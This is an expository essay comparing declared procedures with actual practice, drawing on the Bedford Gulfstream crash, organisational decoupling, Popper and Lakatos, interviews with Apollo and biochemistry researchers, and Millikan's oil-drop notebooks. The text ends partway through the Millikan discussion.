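# Declared procedure and actual decision-making in science and safety-critical organisations

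## What it means for practice to depart from a declared procedure

Scientists, engineers and companies often state publicly how they reach decisions. A research team may announce that it will follow a registered protocol, and an aircraft operator may say that its crews run a checklist before every takeoff. Sociologists, accident investigators, medical researchers and auditors have compared such statements with what the same people and organisations then did.

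On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and all seven people aboard died. The crew had left the gust lock on, a device that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The checklists told them to release the lock when starting the engines and then to check that the controls moved freely, which would have exposed the mistake. Data from the aircraft's recorder showed that the pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015).

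The operator looked careful on paper. It employed only three people, but its operations manual included a system for scoring the risk of each flight, and the fatal flight scored low. In 2012 a third-party auditor had found that the operator met an industry code at the level meant to demonstrate an effective safety management system. The auditor did not watch a flight, because none was scheduled at the time.

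The checklist is an example of a declared procedure: the method, protocol, rule or framework that a person or organisation says it follows. Practice is what people actually did and decided, as far as evidence can establish it. Both pilots were dead, so without a recorder nobody could have counted the missed checks. The recorder logged movements but not the reasons for them. The NTSB concluded that the noncompliance was habitual, which the data show, and also intentional, which is an inference from the data.

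People declare procedures at very different levels of detail. A general methodology, such as a physicist's statement that theories must be exposed to refutation, is among the loosest declarations. A study protocol specifies the outcomes and analyses of one investigation, ideally before the data exist. An operating rule, like the control check, requires a particular person to do a particular thing at a given moment. Corporate frameworks tend to mix broad commitments with specific thresholds. For example, AI companies' frontier safety frameworks link dangerous capabilities of their models to tests and safeguards. The looser the declaration, the more an observer has to interpret it before calling any act a departure.

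### Five possible findings

A comparison of declared procedure with practice can come out in five ways:

- People followed the procedure. A crew moves every control surface through its full range before takeoff.
- They followed it in letter only. Gulfstream showed compliance with the certification rule for the gust lock through a review of drawings, with no functional test, and the finished system did not give the warning that the rule required.
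- They made a disclosed departure, recorded and open to those who rely on the procedure. Suppose a trial team changes its main outcome halfway through and says so, with the reason, in the published paper.
- They made a silent departure, which they did not report to those who rely on the procedure. The Bedford crew's skipped checks came to light only through the recorder.
- They revised the rule, so that an act it would have forbidden became permitted. Suppose a manufacturer deletes the control check from its manual; the same takeoff is now compliant.

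Telling these apart takes some judgement. A waiver, meaning formal permission to proceed although a stated requirement is not met, may be disclosed to a company's managers but not to its customers. Revising a rule is often sensible, because people learn that it was badly written. A revision is suspect mainly when people make it just as the old rule is about to constrain them. An observer who says that someone followed only the letter of a rule needs a view of the rule's purpose, which the people concerned may dispute.

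The NTSB knew of no data on how often business crews performed the control check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA), the industry's trade body, to find some. The resulting report, *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016), covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015. The project team counted a check as valid only if each required surface moved fully in both directions, with allowance for rigging and sensor tolerances. Crews made a partial check on 15.62% of flights and no valid check on 2.03%. About 82% of flights therefore complied, which makes the Bedford crew very unusual.

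Those figures probably understate noncompliance across the industry somewhat. They come from operators with flight-data monitoring programmes, which only about one per cent of business operators had, and such operators are unlikely to be less disciplined than the rest. Some partial checks may also come from confusion about the rule itself, since NBAA noted that manufacturers describe the check differently for different models. Publicity had a modest effect. The share of flights with no valid check fell from 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards, but the overall rate of noncompliance barely changed. It was 17.66% before the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it.

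### Espoused theories and decoupled policies

If asked how to prepare a G-IV for takeoff, the Bedford pilots would presumably have recited the checklist. In their 1974 book *Theory in Practice*, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two scholars of professional learning, supplied the standard terms for the difference between what people say they do and what they do. *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (Gall, 2001) quotes the book at length. A person's espoused theory is the one to which he "gives allegiance, and which, upon request, he communicates to others". His theory-in-use is the one that governs his actions. The two may conflict, and he may not be aware of it.

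Both kinds of theory have the same form: in situation S, to achieve consequence C, do A, given assumptions a₁ … aₙ. A theory-in-use can go badly wrong in its assumptions, because much of the theory is tacit and nobody has written the assumptions down. For example, one G-IV pilot told investigators of the Bedford accident that at least some of his colleagues freed a jammed gust-lock handle by operating the flight power shutoff valve, a technique Gulfstream had not approved. Tests confirmed that it worked on an aircraft parked or taxiing slowly. One of the Bedford pilots apparently tried it at about 150 knots, when the force of the air on the elevator made it very unlikely to work.

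Asking people how they would normally act brings out their espoused theory, so an interview is weak evidence about practice unless something else supports it. Argyris and Schön compared inferring a theory-in-use from behaviour to inferring grammar from speech. In both cases, the observer proposes a rule, looks for regularities and exceptions, and improves the rule. Their own evidence did not fully meet that standard, since they relied mainly on case studies that participants wrote about themselves. They also thought that most professionals regard public testing of their assumptions as intolerably risky. If that is right, a gap between the two theories can persist for years without anyone trying to hide it.

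Organisations can also declare one procedure and follow another. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of them adopt formal structures because the outside world expects to see them. A research department or a safety programme earns legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. But rules designed for general approval often fit particular tasks badly, and close monitoring would expose the misfit. Organisations therefore practise decoupling, which means keeping the formal policy for outside audiences while doing the daily work differently. Managers delegate to professionals, state their goals vaguely and avoid collecting performance data. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals set out to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates.

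Meyer and Rowan argue that inspection also becomes ceremonial. Because it implies distrust and may uncover embarrassing facts, organisations minimise it, and accrediting agencies and boards of trustees help by accepting credentials at face value. The 2012 audit of the Bedford operator fits this description, but a single audit with an innocent scheduling problem is weak evidence for a general theory. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mostly where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research and development units, and less where buyers can inspect the product. They illustrate their propositions but do not test them. They also take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and they describe the good faith that holds these organisations together as "in no way fraudulent".

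After the submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the Titanic, killing five people, the US Coast Guard's final report found "glaring disparities between their written safety protocols and their actual practices" at the operator, OceanGate (quoted in 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). Such a gap does not by itself prove deceit, because it can arise in several ways. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside the firms. They found that firms under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses arose locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge without anyone intending it.

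Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, later distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not carry out a policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they carry it out but it fails to achieve its purpose. Means–ends decoupling is more common where observers cannot easily trace a policy's effects or measure its results. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) applies the distinction to corporate social responsibility, where the harder question is what activities achieve for the environment and society once companies have implemented them.

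People can therefore comply fully with a rule that does not work. Gulfstream built the G-IV with an interlock meant to limit the throttle levers to 6 degrees of travel while the gust lock was on. Investigators found that the levers on nine aircraft in service could move three to four times as far. Pilots who followed every published instruction would still have had less protection than the designers intended, and a study of pilots' compliance alone would not have revealed this.

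### Scientific norms and contrary results

In science the declared procedure is often an ethos that nobody has agreed to in writing. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, gave the classic statement of it in 1942 as four norms. Universalism requires scientists to judge claims by impersonal criteria, whoever makes them. Communism, which later writers often call communalism, makes findings common property and rules out secrecy. Disinterestedness requires scientists to put the common enterprise before personal gain. Organised scepticism means that the community scrutinises claims before accepting them. Merton held that these norms belong to science as an institution and are upheld by its sanctions, so the existence of vain or stubborn scientists does not refute him. However, researchers who later interviewed scientists also reported counter-norms, which are opposing working rules such as commitment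 to one's own theory.

Individual researchers who profess a method tend to invoke Karl Popper, whom Crease, in *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, calls the only philosopher of science who is a household name among scientists. Popper's falsificationism rests on the idea that evidence can prove a general theory wrong but can never prove it right. He held that a theory is scientific if it risks refutation, and that scientists should try to refute their theories and give up those that fail. On a quick reading, this sounds like a working rule to drop a theory when its prediction fails.

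It cannot work quite like that, because no theory yields a prediction alone. To get from a theory T to an observation O, a physicist also needs auxiliary hypotheses A₁ … Aₙ, for instance that the instrument is rigid and that the room has an even temperature. The logic is then:

1. If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. So at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

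When a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, but the argument doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906 and left the choice of which premise to reject to the physicist's good sense. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge in general, arguing that one can hold on to any statement if one is willing to change enough of the others.

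When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was responsible, and observers found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, he proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the anomaly. Le Verrier gave the same kind of explanation both times and had no way to know at the time which one would succeed.

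The philosopher Imre Lakatos used cases like these to defend persistence. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), he proposed appraising research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core of central assumptions. Scientists protect the core by adjusting the auxiliary hypotheses around it. Lakatos considered this legitimate while the programme is progressive, meaning that the adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. If scientists only patch the programme after each failure, it is degenerating. Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard has no time limit. Because a degenerating programme may recover, a scientist can always ask for a little longer. I think the objection is sound as far as it goes, and it makes Lakatos's standard more useful to historians than to someone who has to decide this year whether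 to continue a programme.

The American physicist Dayton Miller put physicists in that position in 1925. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had tested whether the speed of light varied with direction, as it should if the Earth moved through a light-carrying ether, and had found no difference of the expected size. Miller repeated the experiment, found a slight difference, and told a meeting of the American Physical Society that it refuted Einstein's theory of relativity, but his audience kept the theory. The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade later treated this as professional misconduct, writing in a passage Crease quotes that the physicists "should instantly have abandoned the theory or at least assigned it to provisional status".

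Crease replies that suspending relativity over one contrary experiment would have been irrational, because many other results agreed with Michelson and Morley and much of physics already relied on the theory. This seems right, but part of his defence is weaker. He credits the sceptics with a gut feeling that something was amiss, which is a guess about their reasoning and would excuse almost any refusal. He also suggests that great scientists often succeed because they are reluctant to let contrary evidence distract them, but people tend to remember the stubborn scientists who turned out to be right. Later work supports the sceptics better. Other experimenters repeated the measurement in the late 1920s and found no such effect, and in 1955 Robert Shankland and colleagues reanalysed Miller's data and attributed his signal to statistical fluctuation and uneven temperature around the apparatus.

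Keeping relativity in 1925 therefore did not in itself breach scientific method, even as Popper prescribed it. Popper accepted that a claimed falsification may be mistaken, but he asked scientists to say beforehand which observations would count as a refutation, and to rescue a theory only with auxiliary hypotheses that others can test. Physicists met the second demand if they blamed heat in Miller's apparatus, since anyone could check the temperature, but not if they blamed some unnamed error and took no interest in whether it existed.

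The charge of a breach becomes much stronger when a scientist has named a result in advance as decisive, obtains it with an instrument he had accepted, and then carries on as before without explanation. It is also strong when he looks for faults only in the experiments that go against him, which violates Merton's norm of universalism, or when he omits the contrary runs from the published paper and still describes the theory as severely tested. This last case is a silent departure in the same sense as the skipped control checks. To establish any of these, a researcher needs a dated record of what the scientist said would count and independent evidence of what he did when the result came in.

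## Interviews with scientists who profess a method

The simplest way to find out how scientists treat results that contradict their theories is to ask them. Interviews can reveal what papers omit, such as whom a scientist distrusts and why he carried on after a disappointing experiment. But as Argyris and Schön warned, the answers may give only an espoused theory. In the more informative studies, researchers therefore either interviewed the same scientists again as new evidence came in or compared what one person said at different points in a single conversation.

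### The Apollo moon scientists

Scientists had published rival theories of the Moon's origin and structure for decades before Apollo 11 brought back the first rock samples in July 1969, and later missions brought back more. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Ian Mitroff asked whether scientists who had committed themselves to a hypothesis before the samples arrived were reluctant to give it up. He interviewed more than 40 of the Apollo scientists four times over three years, between Apollo 11 and 12, 12 and 14, 14 and 15, and 15 and 16.

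He asked them which scientists were most committed to their pet hypotheses and least likely to change their minds because of the Apollo data. They repeatedly named the same three. During the first round, several interviewees had also independently volunteered a typology of their colleagues, ranging from bold theorists who extrapolated far beyond the data to cautious experimenters who dismissed speculation as "finger-painting in the sky". The three scientists named as most committed were also the sample's leading examples of bold theorists.

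Mitroff then had each interviewee rate himself, these three theorists, a typical experimenter and a scientist of intermediate type. The form had ten seven-point scales, each running between opposed adjectives such as biased and impartial, or rigid and flexible. The raters saw the three theorists as brilliant and creative, but also biased, aggressive and rigid. Differences between the types were statistically significant at the 0.001 level. Over the three years, the interviewees saw virtually no shift in the three men's positions on the hypotheses long associated with them.

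The last result is easy to overstate, because it measures persistence only as colleagues perceived it. Mitroff had picked the three because their peers called them stubborn, and he then asked the same peers to describe them. He acknowledged that two of the ten scales only repeated the distinction on which the typology rested. The significance test shows that the raters agreed about a few people, but their shared picture could have been outdated. The raters were also hardly neutral, since the three theorists attracted envy and hostility as well as admiration. One interviewee called one of them a crackpot who harmed science, while another thought it valuable to have people like him.

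Another interviewee said that scientists overstate their beliefs in public because nobody listens to neutral statements. If the three theorists did this, their colleagues would have seen no shift even if their private confidence had fallen. The result also concerns only three famous men, and the scientist whom interviewees regarded as typical of the lunar programme was a specialised experimenter with little taste for theory. A follow-up, *On the Psychology of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1977), added personality tests and again found sharp differences between types. That makes the typology more credible, but personality tests cannot show whether anyone changed his mind about the Moon.

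### Measuring a change of belief

Mitroff also measured the scientists' beliefs more directly, by asking them at various points during the missions how probable they considered each of the competing hypotheses. Mitroff and Mason (1974), in *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*, used information theory to measure how the missions affected the beliefs of 42 scientists.

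A standard measure of this kind, which the economist Henri Theil applied to financial statements, compares two sets of probabilities. Suppose a scientist gives hypothesis i the probability pᵢ before a mission and qᵢ after it. The change in his beliefs is then

I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the unit is the bit. The result is zero if he has not moved at all. It becomes large if he now thinks probable what he used to think very unlikely.

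The following table gives invented probabilities for three accounts of the Moon's origin that scientists debated at the time: that it split off from the Earth, that the Earth captured it, and that the two formed together.

| Invented scientist | Before (split, captured, together) | After (split, captured, together) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, who stays put | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 bits |
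| Baker, who changes his favourite | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.25 bits |
| Clark, who grows surer of his favourite | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.19 bits |

Baker's figure of 0.25 bits is the sum of the contributions from three hypotheses. The first contributes 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.50), which is −0.25. The second contributes nothing because its probability has not changed. The third contributes 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.25), which is 0.50.

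The formula measures the size of a change but not its direction, so Clark scores nearly as high as Baker even though he has become more attached to his theory. The sample average could also be large even if a few people had not changed their views at all. Anyone interested in persistence would need each person's probabilities as well as the score.

Even Adams's refusal to move does not prove that he is stubborn. Under Bayes's theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Baker's shift is therefore correct if the rocks were four times as probable under joint formation as under splitting, and Adams was right not to move if they were equally probable under all three accounts. A researcher can't call him unreasonable without knowing what the rocks implied for each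 theory, which the scientists were still arguing about. Most planetary scientists now favour a fourth account, in which a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth. It appeared in the mid-1970s, after the interviews had ended.

Still, questioning scientists repeatedly has an advantage over asking them to look back. If a scientist gave a hypothesis a probability of 0.8 in 1969 and later says he doubted it all along, interviewers can check this against his earlier answer. That answer records what he said he believed at the time, but not what he would have accepted as a refutation.

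### Counter-norms and the case for commitment

Interviews are better evidence of what scientists approve of than of how they behave. Almost all the scientists in the Apollo interviews laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer of nature. They described themselves and their colleagues as advocates who did everything short of cheating to gather favourable evidence and tried to falsify only their opponents' theories. One said that a good scientist will change his theory if the preponderance of evidence goes against it, but is basically looking to defend it. The same scientist thought that scientists unconsciously give less priority to data that contradict their views.

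In *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), Mitroff set out a list of counter-norms, each opposed to a norm that Merton or his followers had attributed to science. The list, which he called tentative, appears in full in PSU Psychology's *Scientific norms and counter-norms*. It includes these pairs:

| Official norm | Counter-norm |
|---|---|
| Emotional neutrality helps scientists to be rational | Emotional commitment helps scientists to be rational |
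| Universalism: judge a claim without regard to who makes it | Particularism: judge a claim largely by who makes it |
| Communism: communicate findings fully and openly | Solitariness: keep control of one's discoveries, with secrecy where necessary |
| Disinterestedness: seek satisfaction by serving the scientific community | Interestedness: seek it by serving one's own circle of colleagues |
| Organised scepticism: doubt one's own findings as well as those of others | Organised dogmatism: believe one's own findings with utter conviction and doubt those of others |

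A counter-norm differs from a common failing in that people think they ought to follow it. Mitroff had direct evidence of this for commitment, because his interviewees defended it as well as admitting to it. They said that without it nobody would overcome the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the Moon. They also argued that biased scientists ensure that somebody argues each side of a question, and that authors who hedge are ignored, so they have to overcommit themselves, though not so far that colleagues dismiss them as crackpots.

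Mitroff argued from these remarks that scientists in general seldom test their own ideas dispassionately. Instead, they pit their discoveries against each other's, and the conflict tests both sides. If so, removing scientists' commitment to their ideas might remove one of the strongest forces behind testing as well as discovery. He conceded that many of his interviewees' reasons might be rationalisations, but thought that even rationalisations reveal the rules people work by.

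The interviews are much better evidence that scientists hold these attitudes than that the attitudes have the benefits claimed for them. The case for commitment comes from people with a motive to excuse it, and Mitroff did not compare fields with more and less committed members. The adversarial argument also assumes that opponents have the money and instruments to run a test and that enough onlookers will change sides when they see the result, and these conditions may not hold. A small field in which one theorist controls the funding would have strong commitment but little testing. Mitroff left it to other papers to explain how objectivity could emerge from a contest between committed opponents.

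The study challenges Popper less than its tone suggests. Mitroff allowed that his material was compatible with some forms of falsificationism, since these scientists did test their ideas. Popper wrote in 1970 that the dogmatic scientist has an important role, because a theory's strength never becomes clear if its defenders give it up too easily. If rivals try to refute each other's theories, a scientific community can come fairly close to Popper's method even when few of its members apply it to their own. But a scientist who says he tries to refute his own theory, when in practice he only defends it, still misdescribes what he does.

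Lunar science was also unusual. One interviewee pointed out that theorists dominated the field because experimental work on the Moon had been impossible until two years earlier. Mitroff accepted that the scientists he interviewed might be more aggressive than average. He added that scientists who heard him speak tended to insist their own discipline was different, while readily believing the worst of other disciplines.

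*Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* supports an idea that Merton had developed with the sociologist Elinor Barber, that social institutions contain potentially conflicting norms, so it is not a rejection of Merton. Such conflicts make it difficult to compare norms with conduct. Scientists obey one norm if they share their data and its opposite if they hide them, so the norms and counter-norms together permit almost anything unless somebody specifies when each applies. In 1976, the British sociologist Michael Mulkay suggested instead that scientists draw on such norms mainly as a vocabulary for justifying or criticising what someone has done.

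### Biochemists who said they followed Popper

Mulkay pursued this idea with Nigel Gilbert in a study of bioenergetics, the branch of biochemistry that deals with how living things produce and store energy. Researchers in the field had argued for years about how cells make ATP, the molecule that temporarily stores their energy. Supporters of chemical coupling looked for an intermediate compound that passes on the energy. According to the rival chemiosmotic theory, cells pump protons across a membrane and use their return flow to drive ATP production. The British biochemist Peter Mitchell proposed this theory in 1961 and received the Nobel Prize for it in 1978. He talked like a falsificationist. *Peter D Mitchell*, a page on the quotation site QuotesSense, credits him with saying that scientists "must test a new theory to destruction, if possible".

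*Putting Philosophy to Work* (Mulkay and Gilbert, 1981) analyses what biochemists said about Popper. According to Riesch's summary in *On the philosophical talk of scientists*, the biochemists said that science follows falsificationism, but spoke of human failings when they discussed particular people, above all their rivals. They would say, for example, that a certain scientist talked about being a Popperian but clearly failed to put it into practice. So a scientist could sincerely present his work as an application of Popper's method while a colleague cited the same work as a departure from it.

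Mulkay and Gilbert argued that Popper's rules cannot be used to choose between these two descriptions, because the rules do not specify how to apply them in a given case. A scientist who promises to give up any theory that fails a severe test must still decide whether a given test was severe, whether the experimenter carried it out competently and whether the result contradicts the theory. Biochemists who disagree about the theory are likely to disagree about these questions too. They could adopt another rule about what makes an experiment competent, but someone would have to interpret that rule as well.

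In an interview that the two sociologists printed later, a biochemist whom they call Cookson described a dispute over his own work. He had published evidence that certain substances bound to a membrane but did not pass through it. When a colleague, called Stephenson, challenged the paper, Cookson told his laboratory that Stephenson could not be right, because they had tried every control they could think of. Stephenson turned out to have tried something they had not thought of. At the time, an observer could have said either that Cookson was ignoring a refutation or that he was properly distrusting a doubtful experiment. To choose, the observer would have had to know which experiment was sound, and once that was known, the biochemists would no longer have needed Popper's rule. Cookson concluded that "there are no set rules".

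That goes too far, because a rule that is hard to apply in some cases can be clear in others. The argument shows only that Popper's rules can't be followed like a recipe. If Cookson had refused to read Stephenson's paper, or had left an unfavourable experiment out of his own, no reading of Popper would excuse him. Instead, he admitted the mistake. Popper also requires scientists to say beforehand what result would refute their theory, which leaves less room for interpretation. They can reduce it further by specifying the controls that a test must include.

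It is also hard to tell what a scientist has declared when he calls himself a Popperian. Riesch interviewed 40 physicists, chemists and biologists, most in Britain and the rest in Paris. When Riesch asked what distinguishes science from other pursuits, seven brought up Popper unprompted, and only seven had never heard of Popper. But 20 said there must be more to science than falsification. One physicist explained that scientists keep the hypotheses they have verified and throw out those they have falsified, and then endorsed falsificationism, although Popper denied that anyone can verify a general theory. Riesch also read 30 popular science books. In one of them, Stephen Hawking attributes to Popper a positivist approach that Popper opposed for much of his career.

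Riesch concludes that Popper has become a badge of membership. Scientists who believe they do science properly assume they follow Popper, and if they notice a disagreement, they may suppose he would have agreed with them. Riesch cautions that the counts are rough because many answers were hard to classify. Even so, a self-described Popperian who departs from Popper's books does not necessarily depart from the method they profess, because they may be doing exactly what they meant by "Popperian".

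### Two ways of talking about science

In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) asked why the same scientists describe research so differently on different occasions. They distinguished two interpretative repertoires, or stocks of phrases and explanations that speakers draw on. Scientists write research papers in the empiricist repertoire, which presents their beliefs as following from the experimental evidence. The contingent repertoire, which they use mostly in informal talk, explains beliefs by personality, ambition, friendship and prejudice.

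The biochemists switched consistently between the two kinds of explanation when they discussed mistakes. They attributed correct views, usually including their own, to the evidence, and errors to the failings of the people who made them. This happened more than 60 times in 34 interview transcripts, according to Gilbert and Mulkay's chapter *The truth will out*. The pattern resembles the complaint about the false Popperian. A speaker who is sure that his rival is wrong needs to explain how a competent biochemist could be mistaken, and he can do so by saying that the rival failed to follow the proper method.

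Sometimes a speaker applied both repertoires to the same events and had to reconcile them. The interviewers asked a biochemist, called Richardson in the book, whether there were general criteria for choosing between theories. He began with Occam's razor, which favours the theory with the fewest assumptions. He said that it did not guarantee being right, then that in the long run it did, and then that it was useful to bear in mind. But he went on to say that "it would be dishonest to say that that's how it actually works". He said researchers also relied on intuition and on their sense of which colleagues were honest and capable, and that charisma partly determined which speakers people paid attention to at meetings. After a pause, he concluded that ultimately only the scientific facts were important.

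Gilbert and Mulkay call the final step the "truth will out" device. The speaker says that personal influences matter in the short run but evidence prevails in the long run, so he doesn't have to retract anything he has said about either. Richardson did not explain how the facts overcome the charisma, and few of the others did. Gilbert and Mulkay found ten cases of the device, seven of which ended the speaker's turn.

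Scientists on the losing side can use the device too. Another biochemist, called Hawkins, rejected every theory available at the time. He said that 90% of the field had once believed in chemical coupling, that 90% now believed in chemiosmosis, and that neither majority proved anything. He was still confident that time would tell, but he set no time limit, just as Lakatos set none in his standard for research programmes.

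Gilbert and Mulkay infer that scientists separate facts from personalities when they talk about their research, not when they do it. Speakers look for personal influences only behind beliefs they now consider mistaken, so the beliefs they accept always seem to have been free of such influences. This is a good reason not to rely on scientists' testimony that science corrects itself, but it is not evidence that science fails to do so, because a self-serving story can still be true. A historian could test the claim by dating the main experiments and checking whether biochemists changed sides soon after them, and whether the theory's opponents moved as well as its supporters.

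### Accounts and actions

In their opening chapter, *Scientists' discourse as a topic*, the two sociologists concluded from this variety that interviews yield accounts of action, which are never simply descriptions of what happened. Their example was Marlan Blissett, who had interviewed scientists from an overlapping network of biochemists about ten years earlier. Blissett concluded that scientific work is political and that salesmanship and manipulation help decide which theories succeed. As evidence, he quoted scientists who described their own or others' conduct in these terms.

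Gilbert and Mulkay reduce Blissett's procedure to four steps, which they consider typical of qualitative research. The researcher collects statements, looks for similarities among them, takes the frequent ones at face value and presents a generalised version as his own finding. The third step is weak because people fit what they say to the situation, so similar statements may reflect a similar setting rather than similar conduct. Blissett asked the biochemists about the politics of a controversy, which may have encouraged political answers. In Gilbert and Mulkay's own transcripts, scientists often gave quite different versions of the same events within one interview.

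It is hard to tell reliable accounts from unreliable ones using interviews alone. In a hypothetical example, Scientist A calls B's actions political, C calls them selfless, and B says things that support both views. The analyst might discount A's statement because A is B's rival, but would first have to establish the rivalry from other interviews, which are open to the same doubt, and doing more interviews may only add more versions.

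If this is right, neither a scientist's claim that he tried to refute his own theory nor a rival's denial establishes what he did. Agreement among many interviewees is weaker evidence than one would expect, because they may share a way of talking. Mitroff's picture of science as a contest between advocates is open to this objection, because he largely accepted his interviewees' description of scientists as partisans. The objection applies less to the probability estimates he collected repeatedly, because the scientists answered the same kind of question each time and what matters is how their answers changed.

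Critics replied that experienced sociologists develop a craft skill in judging testimony. Everyone can see, they said, that an interview transcript is more informative about a research network than a page from a telephone directory. Gilbert and Mulkay reasonably answered that it is much easier to judge whether a document is relevant than whether it is accurate, and that if researchers have such a skill they ought to study it and make it explicit. Their further claim, that scientists' accounts vary too much for any degree of skill to separate the sound parts from the rest, is much harder to defend. Historians and courts regularly deal with conflicting witnesses, if imperfectly, by checking testimony against documents and physical evidence that the witnesses did not produce for the occasion.

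The objection also applies to the sociologists' own work, because they have to decide which repertoire a passage belongs to, and another reader may decide differently. Riesch heard plenty of contingent talk from his interviewees but found no obvious separation between the two repertoires. Many told him that the logical and social sides of science are both necessary. He suggests this may be because he asked them directly how the two fitted together. If so, his result counts against a sharp division between the repertoires but supports the broader claim that scientists' answers depend on the question.

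One response is to keep interviewing scientists but to study the talk itself. *Scientists' interview talk* (Potter and Mulkay, 1985) treats the interview as a technique for revealing how participants interpret their world. This avoids the problem but has a considerable limitation, since it leaves open whether the scientists followed the method they professed.

Watching scientists at work does not entirely remove the difficulty. Gilbert and Mulkay point out that an observer who sees people handling instruments in a laboratory cannot tell from this whether they are trying to refute a hypothesis or routinely checking the apparatus. To find out, he has to rely on what the scientists say or write. The flight recorder at Bedford could not show the pilots' motives either, but it could establish the departure from the rule without their accounts, because the rule required only a movement.

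The argument about accounts and actions is therefore strongest against rules about purposes and attitudes, such as Popper's demand that scientists try to refute their own theories. It is much weaker against rules that require an act that leaves a trace. A researcher who doubts a biochemist's claim to follow Popper can ask him which result would have changed his mind and which experiment could have produced it. His answer is still only an account, but it names an experiment, and the researcher can look for evidence that he ran it.

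## Notebooks and design files compared with published accounts

A scientist's laboratory notebook is the obvious place to look for an experiment he says he ran. He wrote it at the time and mostly for himself, often before he knew which results he would have to defend. Historians who use notebooks this way start with a definite public statement about procedure. They find the private record of the same work, list each difference between the two, and ask whether it changed the result. The last step takes the most technical knowledge, because a finding can still be sound when a statement about procedure is false, and an omission that looks trivial can invalidate it.

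### Millikan's oil drops

In August 1913 the American physicist Robert Millikan published a very precise measurement of e, the charge on the electron. He was in a long dispute with Felix Ehrenhaft of the University of Vienna, who had measured what he took to be smaller charges on tiny metal particles. The paper reported results for 58 oil drops, which Millikan described as "not a selected group" but "all of the drops experimented on during 60 consecutive days".

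To measure a drop, Millikan timed it as it fell between two metal plates, then switched on an electric field of strength E that pulled it back up. If the drop falls at speed v₁ and rises at speed v₂, its charge is

q = 6πηr(v₁ + v₂) / E,

where η is the viscosity of air and r is the radius of the drop. Millikan could not measure r directly, so he calculated it from the falling speed, which makes r proportional to the square root of η. The charge is therefore proportional to η to the power 3/2. Very small drops also need a correction to this formula, which he estimated from the drops themselves. He then looked for a unit of which all the charges were whole multiples.

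SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud* points out that Millikan published barely a third of the 175 drops in his notebooks. That fraction overstates the mismatch, because the notebooks begin in October 1911, the earliest published drop dates from 13 February 1912, and Millikan never claimed to have reported the earlier runs. Between that date and 16 April he recorded 107 drops, of which he published 58 and left out 49. Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* instead gives 189 observations, with 140 of them in the paper, which cannot be a count of drops if Millikan published 58. Segerstråle (1995), in *Good to the Last Drop?*, described the versions used in ethics teaching as "canned" pedagogy, and the conflicting totals support that description.

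Millikan also wrote comments beside his calculations, calling some drops beautiful and telling himself to publish them. Beside a drop from 15 March 1912 he wrote "Error high will not use". The previous December he had called another drop almost exactly right and the best he ever had, which implies that he already had a correct value in mind. But he never published the December drop, so he did not simply publish the drops he liked best.

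The historian Gerald Holton brought Millikan's notebooks into the discussion in *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), which explained each physicist's choices about data by what he took for granted. Millikan was convinced that charge came in whole units, so when a drop gave a fraction he assumed that something had gone wrong with the run. Ehrenhaft was willing to accept such results as real, and could have read some of Millikan's discarded drops as evidence for his own theory. On Holton's reading, Millikan's conviction helped him through a period when the data were too messy to settle the question. The journalists Broad and Wade later used the same notebooks to accuse Millikan of deception.

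Millikan had been more open in a 1910 paper, where he graded his observations by quality and mentioned discarding a drop whose charge came out about 30% too low. Ehrenhaft then recalculated Millikan's published data, drop by drop, and used them against him. By 1913 Millikan therefore had an obvious motive for saying less, though this does not prove that he acted on it.

The most detailed defence is *In Defense of Robert Andrews Millikan* (2000) by David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, where Millikan spent his later career. Goodstein argued that Millikan excluded drops because his observations of them were incomplete. Some drops were so small that collisions with air molecules jostled them, and others fell too fast to time accurately. APS's *August, 1913* notes that elsewhere in his 1913 paper Millikan described the 58 drops as those on which he had made a complete series of observations.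 Goodstein also argued that the sentence about an unselected group belongs to a passage on the correction for small drops, and that Millikan meant only that all 58 fitted his formula.

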